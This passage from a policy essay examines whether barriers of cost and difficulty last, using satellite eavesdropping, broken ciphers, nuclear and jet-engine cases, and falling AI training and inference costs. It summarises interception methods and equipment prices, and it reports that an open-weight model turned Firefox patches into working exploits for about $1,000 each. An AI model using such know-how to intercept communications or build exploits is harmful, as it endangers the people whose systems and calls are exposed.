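The need to support old devices doesn't fully explain why new equipment remained unencrypted. Fabbri summarizes von der Ropp as saying that a brand-new civilian Iridium phone still uses the thirty-year-old protocol. Iridium could have kept the old link for old devices and added encryption to new phones, much as mobile operators have run several generations of network side by side. Jedermann and colleagues think it likely that some newer Iridium services do have better protection. Extending that protection to ordinary phones would have required new handsets, new SIM cards and changes at the gateways. The customers most worried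 about eavesdropping had already bought their own encryption, so the company may not have felt much pressure to pay for these changes.

Iridium also seems to have engaged little with the people who found the problems. Sec said in 2015 that nobody from the company had been in touch. Jedermann and colleagues first told Iridium about their preliminary findings in December 2023. They submitted a detailed report through its official vulnerability-reporting channel on 14 August 2025 and followed up eight days later, but had received no reply to the report when they wrote their paper. If Iridium still didn't reply, they planned to notify a national cybersecurity agency before presenting the work at USENIX Security 2026, a major academic conference. Laskov (2026) summarised the findings for a security newsletter on 13 November, in *Cybersecurity analysis of the Iridium satellite network*. He linked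 to the preprint from March and mentioned no response from the company.

Rocket Lab may soon be responsible for the old radio link. Nordqvist (2026), in *Iridium shareholders approve Rocket Lab takeover*, reports that about 99.6% of the votes cast on 24 September supported the $8 billion sale, which still depends on regulators and financing. If the sale closes, Rocket Lab would have to decide how long to keep supporting devices that cannot encrypt.

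## Do barriers of cost and difficulty usually fall?

Iridium is a single case and may or may not be typical. Barriers of cost and difficulty have also failed elsewhere in radio, some within a few years. Others, most famously the barrier to nuclear weapons, have held for decades against opponents with far more money than the two hobbyists in Munich who overcame Iridium's. Nobody knows what share of such barriers fail, but the ones that fell have features in common that the lasting ones lack.

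### The ban on cellular scanners

The unencrypted American mobile phones of around 1990 were analogue, so people could listen in with a scanner, a receiver that steps through frequencies until it finds a signal. *the verboten band* (Crawford, 2020) describes a 1990 newspaper article in which the owner of an electronics shop recalled hearing men phone their wives to say they would be late, and then phone their girlfriends. Congress had made such listening illegal in 1986, but the authorities rarely enforced the law.

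In 1992 Congress restricted the equipment instead. The RadioReference Wiki's *Cell blocked* traces the ban to an amendment that Senator Larry Pressler added to a bill about pay-per-call phone services. The amendment required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, to refuse approval to any scanner that could receive the cellular bands or that a user could readily alter to do so. According to the FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999), companies had to stop making and importing such scanners by 26 April 1994. People could still use and sell scanners already in the country, and the phones continued to broadcast every call unencrypted.

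The barrier began to fail almost immediately. In February 1997 a congressional subcommittee watched a demonstration of how easily someone could modify a shop-bought scanner to pick up calls. Two years later, the House Committee on Commerce's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999) found that manufacturers still weren't building scanners in a way that effectively prevented this. The FCC tightened its rules the same year, requiring manufacturers to put the tuning circuits out of reach, design the scanner so that tampering would probably break it, and fix a warning label to the case. The FCC also used obscurity to support the ban, which was itself there to protect unencrypted calls. It stopped releasing the circuit diagrams that manufacturers sent in with their applications, since these would help anyone who wanted to modify a scanner.

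The committee also considered the digital phones that were replacing analogue ones safer, because equipment to intercept them cost $10,000 to $30,000, compared with $200 for an analogue scanner. It wanted the law to prevent a market in cheaper digital scanners. This was sensible, because a mass market usually brings such prices down. But a ban on scanners doesn't stop anyone from selling general-purpose radios. A hobbyist in the forum thread *Is it time to lift the cellular coverage ban* points out that a $20 SDR can tune to the forbidden frequencies, and Crawford notes that many SDRs don't comply with the restriction.

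By the time cheap SDRs were common, eavesdroppers had little left to hear. Large carriers had to offer analogue service until 2008, when they all shut it down, and the digital services that now use those frequencies are encrypted. Eavesdropping itself remains illegal, but the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) lists the scanner ban among rules to repeal because the technology it dealt with is obsolete. The official notice, the FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2026), set the repeal for 27 March 2026 unless somebody raised a significant objection.

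The ban worked badly for about fourteen years, and then encryption solved the problem. Crawford argues that the ban also did some harm by hiding the weakness and letting carriers keep an insecure system for longer than they should have. Regulators share the blame because they required analogue service.

### Secret ciphers and a tracking service

Two of Iridium's rivals did encrypt their calls, Thuraya with a cipher called GMR-1 and Inmarsat with one called GMR-2. The standards body that published the specifications for both systems left the ciphers out, so outsiders could not check how secure they were.

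A German team recovered both in early 2012. *Cryptanalysis of Satellite Phone Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces the team's summary of its method. The researchers downloaded firmware updates that the companies offered freely, wrote a tool to turn the machine code back into readable instructions, and looked for the parts that resembled encryption. They had to do this work twice because the phones had different processors.

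Both ciphers turned out to be weak. GMR-1 was a variant of A5/2, the cipher that GSM's designers had deliberately weakened for some countries. The team adapted an existing attack on A5/2 that needs only the encrypted signal and finds the key in about 2³² (4.3 billion) steps on average, which an ordinary computer can easily do. GMR-2 was a new design. To break it, the attacker also has to know or guess enough of the call's content to work out 50 to 65 bytes of the key stream, the sequence that the cipher combines with the speech.

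Thuraya began service in 2001, so its cipher stayed out of public view for about eleven years. Eavesdropping did not become easy as soon as the cipher was public. *Eavesdropping on Satellite Telecommunication Systems* (Driessen, 2012) describes using open-source software to decrypt the researchers' own Thuraya calls. Doing this in real time would still have required a greater investment, according to Dark Reading's *Don't Trust Satellite Encryption, Say German Researchers*. By July 2017, two Chinese researchers could break GMR-2 in a fraction of a second in some cases, according to The Hacker News' *Satellite Phone Encryption Calls Can be Cracked in Fractions of a Second* (2017). As with the formula on Iridium's SIM cards, secrecy had mostly kept outsiders from noticing the flaws.

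Globalstar, another satellite company, made a claim much like Iridium's. It runs a one-way service for devices that send short messages, such as cargo trackers and emergency beacons for hikers. A support page whose address dates it to February 2009 described these messages as "extremely difficult" to intercept. The company reasoned that the devices spread a weak signal over a wide band, which makes it hard to detect.

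In *Breaking Globalstar Satellite Communications*, Moore disproved this claim with a software-defined radio (SDR), presenting the results at a security conference in 2015, six years after the claim was made. The messages were not encrypted, and every device Moore examined used the same pattern to spread its signal, so anyone who worked out the pattern from one device could read the others. Moore published working code. The service also could not check who had sent a message, and Moore warned that an outsider could fake a tracker's position or cancel a call for help.

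### Geostationary satellites

Geostationary satellites orbit at high altitude and appear to stand still in the sky. Besides television, they carry private data links for organisations with remote sites, and one satellite's signal can cover up to a third of the Earth. Researchers had assumed that only a government could afford to intercept this traffic on a wide scale.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Look Up*, intercepted satellite traffic from a university roof in San Diego with equipment that cost less than $800. *Satellites Are Leaking the World's Secrets* (Greenberg and Burgess, 2025) lists the prices as $185 for the dish, $140 for the mount, $195 for the motor and $230 for the tuner card. Over seven months, the team scanned 39 satellites and 411 transponders, the relays on a satellite that each repeat one band of signals. About half of the links carried readable internet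 traffic.

Some of it was sensitive. Nine hours of recordings from links that served T-Mobile's remote phone masts contained the phone numbers of 2,711 users and the content of calls and texts. The team also found Mexican military records with the locations of aircraft and armoured vehicles, repair orders from Mexico's state electricity company, and passwords for Walmart's stock system.

It is hard to say when this barrier fell. Other researchers published work on intercepting satellite links as early as 2005, and a European team read data from 13 transponders in 2019. In *Security and Privacy Issues of Satellite Communication in the Aviation Domain*, Baselt, Pavur and colleagues (2022) intercepted aircraft traffic with equipment costing $393. They wrote that expensive receivers had once "acted as a protective barrier" for aviation and that software-defined radios (SDRs) had removed it. But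 they used a television tuner card themselves because it was faster than an SDR. Satellite television had created a market for cheap dishes and tuners, and its fans had built free software and public lists of satellites, so cost had probably stopped being the main obstacle years earlier.

The remaining obstacle was the amount of work required. Satellite links use many different formats, several of them proprietary, and the best public tool could read only one variant. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on 346 of their recordings, it found internet packets in 52, while the program they wrote found them in 238. They also spent hundreds of hours on the roof adjusting the dish. They have since published the program, so anyone who repeats the study can skip much of the work.

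Aaron Schulman, one of the study's leaders, told Greenberg and Burgess that the satellite industry's method of security was to assume nobody would ever check. This is probably only part of the explanation. Some equipment makers charge extra for encryption, and Panasonic told the team that encryption could use up 20–30% of a link's capacity. Several organisations thought their traffic was encrypted, but a faulty setting had switched encryption off. Satellite television companies, which lose money when people watch without paying, have encrypted their broadcasts for decades.

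Many of the affected organisations could fix the problem quickly because their equipment already supported encryption. T-Mobile turned it on within weeks, and UC San Diego's *The Sky is Full of Secrets* names Walmart and the Alaskan phone company KPU among those that followed. Iridium can't simply turn on encryption for its older devices. The damage when this kind of barrier falls can therefore vary widely, depending on how hard the system is to repair.

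### Nuclear weapons and jet engines

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out how hard it would be for another country to design a bomb. It gave the job to two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden later took Pipkorn's place. All three had recent doctorates but no experience with nuclear weapons, and they could use only public information. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing and the laboratory's experts sent back a result.

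The physicists thought the simplest type of bomb would be too easy to design to prove anything, so they chose a harder one. They had a design by late 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged it credible. The *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) is named for the question of which country, the "Nth", would get the bomb next. The experiment strongly suggested that secrecy about the design was a weak barrier even then, though it was an imperfect test because the physicists worked at a leading laboratory and nobody built their design.

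President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. One reason is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are still very hard to make. The plants that produced them took more than 80% of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, while the laboratory that designed the bombs took about 4%. Better technology has since lowered the cost, but not enough for a small group to afford it.

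Stolen plans can leave much of the difficulty in place. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years and a large national programme to produce material for a bomb. Khan's network later sold Libya centrifuge designs, thousands of parts and a weapon design, but Libya had not enriched a useful amount of uranium when it gave up the project in 2003.

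The difficulty of building a nuclear bomb only partly explains why so few states have one. Japan and Germany could almost certainly have built one and chose not to, and treaties, inspections and American security guarantees influenced other countries. The barrier also didn't stop every determined government, since North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. It resembles Iridium's barrier in that respect, but unlike Iridium's, it has never become cheap to overcome. Eighty years after the first bomb, no private group is known to have built one.

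Jet engines are a useful second case because no treaty limits them. In the late 1940s Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce engines, and Soviet engineers soon built a copy to power the MiG-15, which was fighting over Korea by the end of 1950. Copying a modern fighter engine is much harder. Its turbine blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and they stay intact only because of how the maker grows the metal and cuts cooling channels through it.

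Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this is true of advanced weapons in general. They say weapons have become so much more complex that copying them has got harder overall. This contradicts many scholars' assumption that countries that are behind can catch up cheaply by copying, particularly now that they can buy components on the world market and steal plans over the internet. Before the First World War, they note, Germany took about three years to put its own equivalent of Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, into service. China spent far longer trying to match the American F-22 fighter, even though hackers had stolen a great deal of data on American aircraft. Much of what a manufacturer knows is tacit, or hard to write down, so it isn't in the files hackers can steal.

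The engine was one of China's main problems. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with Russian engines, and Chinese ones began to replace them only around 2021. China has therefore made progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote, and their two cases can't prove a general rule. The difficulty of building jet engines delayed China for a long time, but not permanently.

The engine barrier has also lasted because engines keep improving. China could easily build a 1940s engine today, but American engines have kept getting better while it tried to catch up. Iridium's signal format hardly changed after 1998, so eavesdroppers had as long as they needed. The nuclear barrier is more impressive than the engine barrier because it has lasted even though the standard for being a nuclear power hasn't risen. A country that built a copy of a 1945 bomb would still be one.

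### Why some barriers last

One difference between barriers that have fallen and those that haven't is whether ordinary shops sell the scarce input. The people who broke the radio systems used equipment that manufacturers had made cheap for television viewers and computer users. Highly enriched uranium has had no consumer market to push its price down. Commercial demand alone isn't enough to lower a barrier. Airlines buy thousands of jet engines, but the makers keep the ability to build them to themselves.

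Copying one person's solution can also remove a barrier for others, but only if the solution was the scarce part. Moore's program and the Munich hobbyists' code work for whoever downloads them. A bomb design is also easy to copy, but a second country with the same design still has to produce its own uranium or plutonium.

Finally, some technologies need **a large plant that other people can see**, which gives outsiders something to inspect, sabotage or destroy and so helps keep the barrier up. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was still under construction when an exile group revealed it in 2002, and inspectors were visiting within months. Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Eavesdropping needs no such plant. An eavesdropper's dish looks like any other dish and gives off no signal, and the FCC could regulate a few dozen scanner companies but not what every scanner owner did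 at a workbench. With jet engines, the size of the plant matters mainly because of its cost, since nobody has tried to stop China from building engine factories.

These cases cannot show which difference matters most, because the differences nearly always occur together. In all the radio cases, the equipment was cheap, the solution was easy to copy and the work needed no large plant. The nuclear case is the opposite on all three counts, apart from the bomb design. It is harder to predict what happens to a technology that combines the two patterns, as AI does. Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but training a frontier model takes enormous data centres.

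### Why there is no failure rate

All the barriers in the radio cases failed, but those cases can't establish how often such barriers fail in general. The failure rate is the number of barriers that fell divided by the number that people relied on, and both numbers are unknown.

Barriers that hold are hard to count because they attract little attention. A researcher who spends six months on a satellite signal and gets nowhere will rarely publish a paper about it. There may be many obscure systems that nobody has broken, or that nobody has tried to break. If so, the published cases make barriers seem more likely to fail than they are.

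Secret successes have the opposite effect. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who reviewed the geostationary study, told Greenberg and Burgess that he would be shocked if intelligence agencies "of any size" weren't already exploiting the same signals. A government that can read an enemy's messages has good reason to keep quiet about it, as does a criminal. Some barriers that seem intact have therefore probably fallen, and those known to have fallen may have done so earlier than the public dates suggest.

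| Barrier | People relied on it from | First public break | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium's signal complexity | 1998, start of service | 2014, pager messages | 16 years |
| Ban on cellular scanners | 1994, end of production | 1997, demonstration to Congress | 3 years |
| Secrecy of the GMR-1 cipher | 2001, start of Thuraya's service | 2012 | 11 years |
| Globalstar's weak, spread signal | 2009, date of the claim | 2015 | 6 years |

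These times can't be averaged into a useful forecast. Each is the longest the barrier could have kept everyone out, and some outsiders may have got through much sooner. The starting points also differ. Globalstar's service, for example, began before its claim, so measuring from the start of service would give a longer time.

The examples of lasting barriers are also a biased sample. Nuclear weapons and fighter engines come to mind because they are famous for being difficult, while the many industrial secrets that competitors copied within a year or two attract little interest.

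A better estimate would come from a survey that chose its targets before anyone knew which were weak. Zhang and colleagues came close, because they recorded every transponder they could receive, not just the ones that looked easy. They could not identify the format of 80 of their 346 recordings (23%), so obscure formats did defeat them fairly often in that sense. But they could still search those recordings for anything shaped like an internet packet. Packets made up more than 57% of the data in the most readable tenth and less than 1.3% in the least readable tenth. The team often couldn't tell whether the unreadable data was encrypted or just in an unfamiliar format.

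## How long can the cost of computing keep an AI capability scarce?

Only a few organisations can afford the data centres needed to train a frontier model, so cost is one of the main reasons to expect that dangerous AI capabilities will stay scarce. Cost is also easier to forecast than most barriers. If you know how fast the price of something is falling, you can estimate when a given buyer will be able to afford it, whereas nobody in 1998 could have predicted when a hobbyist would work out Iridium's signal format.

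Suppose that creating a capability costs C today, that an actor can spend B, and that the cost falls by a factor of r every year. After t years the cost is C divided by r^t, and the barrier ends when this equals B. Solving for t gives the barrier's lifetime in years:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If a model costs $100 million to train and a group has $1 million, C/B is 100. The group has to wait about 4.2 years to afford the training if the cost falls threefold each year, or two years if it falls tenfold each year.

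The lifetime depends little on C. Making the model ten times as expensive adds only 2.1 years at r = 3 and one year at r = 10. The actor's budget may also grow. If it doubles every year while costs fall threefold, the effective rate is 6 and the wait drops from 4.2 years to 2.6. An actor who already has more than C faces no cost barrier.

### The same bet in encryption

Encryption also relies on computing being scarce, because a cipher is secure only while trying every key is too expensive. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, of which there are about 72 quadrillion. In July 1998, a few months before Iridium began commercial service, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

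Cryptographers knew how to fix this with longer keys. Each extra bit doubles C, so if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, each bit adds 18 months of protection. Going from 56 bits to 128 adds 72 bits, or 108 years of protection.

An AI developer has no such setting, and has to pay C before anyone else does, and so wants it to be as low as possible. Attackers have no better way to break a good cipher than trying keys, so they have to wait for cheaper hardware, whereas someone who wants to copy an AI capability benefits from both cheaper hardware and better training methods.

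### How fast training gets cheaper

*Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, a little slower than the 18 months in the encryption example. Epoch AI divides the total computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar improved very little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If chips were the only thing improving, r would be 1.49, and a group with a hundredth of the necessary money would have to wait eleven and a half years.

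Software shortens the wait considerably. It includes both the training method and the data that developers train on, and better software means that a model of the same ability needs less computation. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a more informal piece, gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying these figures by the rate for chips gives the following waits:

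| Yearly fall in training compute needed | r, with cheaper chips | Wait if C/B = 100 | Wait if C/B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 11.5 years | 23 years |
| 2× | 3.0 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6× | 8.9 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 14.9 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 50× | 74.5 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Estimates of software progress are very rough. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and tests become too easy before anyone can use them to track a long trend. Some studies also assume that every developer has equally good software at any one time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made one well-known estimate of the rate of progress up to nine times too high.

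Individual cases suggest a lower rate than Epoch's best guess. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two examples, both of which include the effect of cheaper hardware. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which is a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year.

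At the other extreme, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers only the cost of reproducing what somebody else has already achieved. This is the right cost to use when estimating how long a barrier will last. But a commenter objected that training compute no longer captures the whole cost. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of the expense from training to use.

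### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version. The company was concerned that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

By then outsiders had already copied GPT-2. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. Anyone with a modest research grant could therefore have paid for the computing, and the six-month delay was mostly the time it took to do the work.

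The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen steeply since 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, maintains nanochat, a free program for training small language models. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy estimates that GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

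| Date | Approximate cost | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $43,000 | 32 TPU v3 chips, 168 hours |
| 2024 | $672 | 8 H100 chips, 24 hours |
| January 2026 | $73 | 8 H100 chips, 3 hours |
| Later record | under $50 | 8 H100 chips, 1.65 hours |

The 2024 figure comes from 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the last comes from Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*. Between 2024 and January 2026, the training time fell eightfold on the same kind of machine, so better chips played no part. Hobbyists had begun competing to train small models as quickly as possible, and the rate rose to roughly fourfold a year. It seems that r depends partly on how many people are trying to lower the cost.

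These costs cover a single successful run, not the failed experiments and years of work, much of it unpaid, that went into the recipe. But the recipe is now public, so the next person doesn't have to repeat that work.

It took nearly seven years for the computing cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 to fall to $100. Hardly anyone needed to train one, because OpenAI had put the weights online for anyone to download in November 2019. The company said at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 therefore shows how quickly the cost of reproducing a capability can fall, but not what happens when that cost limits access to a truly dangerous one.

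### Who gets a capability first

Cheaper training helps everyone, including developers already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects. The **access effect** is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. The **performance effect** is that the same spending buys better performance over time, so the largest spenders reach new capabilities first.

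If a company spends $1 billion on a model with some new capability, and costs then fall fivefold each year, a firm with $10 million can create the same capability after 2.9 years, and an enthusiast with $10,000 after 7.2 years. But by the time the smaller firm can match the original model, $1 billion goes a hundred times as far as it did at first, and the large company has probably moved on to something better.

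The largest spenders have also been raising their budgets. Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Each new capability therefore tends to start with a higher C than the last. If r is about 9, each year of this growth adds roughly seven months to the time a new capability stays out of a fixed budget's reach.

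This is good for the leading companies' profits but only partly good for safety, because the harm a model can do often depends on its absolute ability. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers will use their advantage for defence, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker one helped to create.

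They also note that the leaders' advantage can disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room to improve, so everyone else could catch up. Some dangerous capabilities may never need much computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, and similar specialised biological models could have a low C from the start.

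### Whether small developers get the same gains

The formula assumes one value of r for everyone, but better methods may help large developers more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, had cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Including other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

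The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to about 3,360.

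A factor of 3,360 over eleven years is 2.1 a year. A factor of 76 is about 1.5 a year, which is no faster than chips improve. Combined with cheaper chips, that rate gives an r of 2.2, and a hundredfold shortage of money would last almost six years instead of two. GPT-2's cost fell by a similar factor of 2.5 a year, including hardware improvements.

Another reason not to use the larger total as a forecast is that it compares today's methods with an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget, which nobody ever built. A capability that a developer first created with a transformer can't become 352 times cheaper through a switch to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of future models would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

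According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the evidence that progress has favoured large scale is conclusive. Epoch's sixfold estimate relies on the opposite assumption, that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind Epoch's capability index, acknowledges that this assumption may be wrong.

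"Conclusive" is too strong, however. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the conclusions extend to amounts of computation around 100,000 times larger. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent years learning to scale them up, as they have with transformers.

The team didn't experiment with training data either, and better data may account for much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of switching from GPT-2's design to a recent open model's and from 2019 web text to a modern, carefully filtered collection. Changing the data made the bigger difference, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered. Many of these filtered collections are free to download, so a small developer can benefit without paying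 for the filtering.

Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. The difference implies that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year, and it is hard to explain by the switch to transformers, because both models are transformers. So better software probably does let small developers train an equally capable model with less compute each year, but an r near 3 is a safer assumption for them than an r near 10.

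### Chip export controls

If progress depends on scale, governments can slow it by restricting chips. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These limits are meant to keep C/B high by controlling what a rival can buy, whatever its budget.

Many people thought export controls had failed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, that came close to leading American ones. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that this didn't weaken the case for controls. He had a commercial interest in the question as well as a political one.

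Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was somewhat worse than American models seven to ten months older, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much to train. DeepSeek had only kept up with the trend. He also pointed out that the $6 million paid for one training run, while the company reportedly owned 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion.

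His main argument was that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips. When developers can build the same model for half the money, they spend as much as before, or more, on a better one. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips into China, but a million would be much harder to hide.

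This argument relies on the performance effect, and it can be right even if no particular capability stays scarce for long. If the computing needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, even a hundredfold shortage of computing delays that capability by only 3.3 years. Controls may help the United States stay ahead, which was his aim, but they are much less able to keep China or anyone else from reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability.

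The gap in computing was still very large in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which would put Horinger at around 105,000.

The gap in ability was much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. The report warns that the real difference could be larger, because developers may have adapted their models to popular rankings. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at about four months overall and six to seven months in cyberattack skills.

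The formula would have predicted a longer lag. If r is 9, a developer with 7% of the computing should be more than fourteen months behind. The comparison is crude, because one site is not a whole country's supply and developers rarely devote a whole site to one model. Even so, Chinese developers seem to be making up for missing chips with methods that hardware controls don't prevent, such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of stronger ones).

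The controls have also been looser than Amodei wanted. He called for a ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 but allowed it again that summer, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The small gap in ability therefore doesn't prove that stricter controls would have failed.

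### Creating a capability and running it

A developer pays for training once but pays for computing every time somebody uses the model. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost, so for them C is only the cost of running the model, which declines at its own rate.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. The price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The team also analysed open-weight models separately, because many firms can offer the same model and competition should keep its price near the true cost. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that the price of these models fell about threefold a year, which they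 attribute to better methods.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reaches a similar figure in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord had argued that recent models owe much of their improvement to longer reasoning, which makes every use expensive, and that this burden would last. Epoch agrees that new capabilities can be expensive at first but expects the cost to fall quickly. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens, or fragments of words, to solve 27% of the problems in a difficult mathematics test. Eight months later, a newer model needed 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third of the earlier model's. At a tenfold yearly decline, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

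This decline may not continue. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of it to distillation into smaller models. Epoch thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't do complicated work, however well it is trained. Distilled models also tend to do better on tests than in practice.

For now, small models are not far behind the best ones. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers often tune small models for the tests.

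Even the newest AI capabilities are often cheap to use. A LessWrong analysis of data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that the cost of running a model relative to paying a person for the same work hadn't risen from one frontier model to the next. Limiting the AI to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in the length of tasks it could complete.

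In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment showing that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a criminal gang can easily afford. If costs keep falling at the current rate, the same attack would cost $100 to $200 one year later.

But a thousand such attacks would cost about $1 million, and the chips might not be available at any reasonable price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for computing to run models seemed to be growing much faster than supply. The companies with the largest data centres can therefore run many more copies of a model than an attacker can, even when both have the same weights.

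Having more computing power helps defenders in cybersecurity, where there are millions of lines of code to check and more copies of a model find more flaws. It helps much less in biology, where someone trying to make a pathogen needs good advice for one project, and a single graphics card may be enough to run a model that can give it.

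## Can scarce expertise keep dangerous AI capabilities out of reach?

A model's advice is only dangerous if the person who receives it can act on it. Every person or group that tries to do harm with a model therefore needs the skill to do so, unless the model can supply it. Building a capable model also takes expertise, but only one team needs it, because once that team releases the weights, everyone else can use the model without knowing how to build one.

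### Know-how that isn't in the files

Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a list of instructions. This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli thought China lacked such knowledge even after hackers had stolen files on American aircraft.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the world could, in a limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If every country stopped designing them and the last experienced designers died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the physics textbooks still available.

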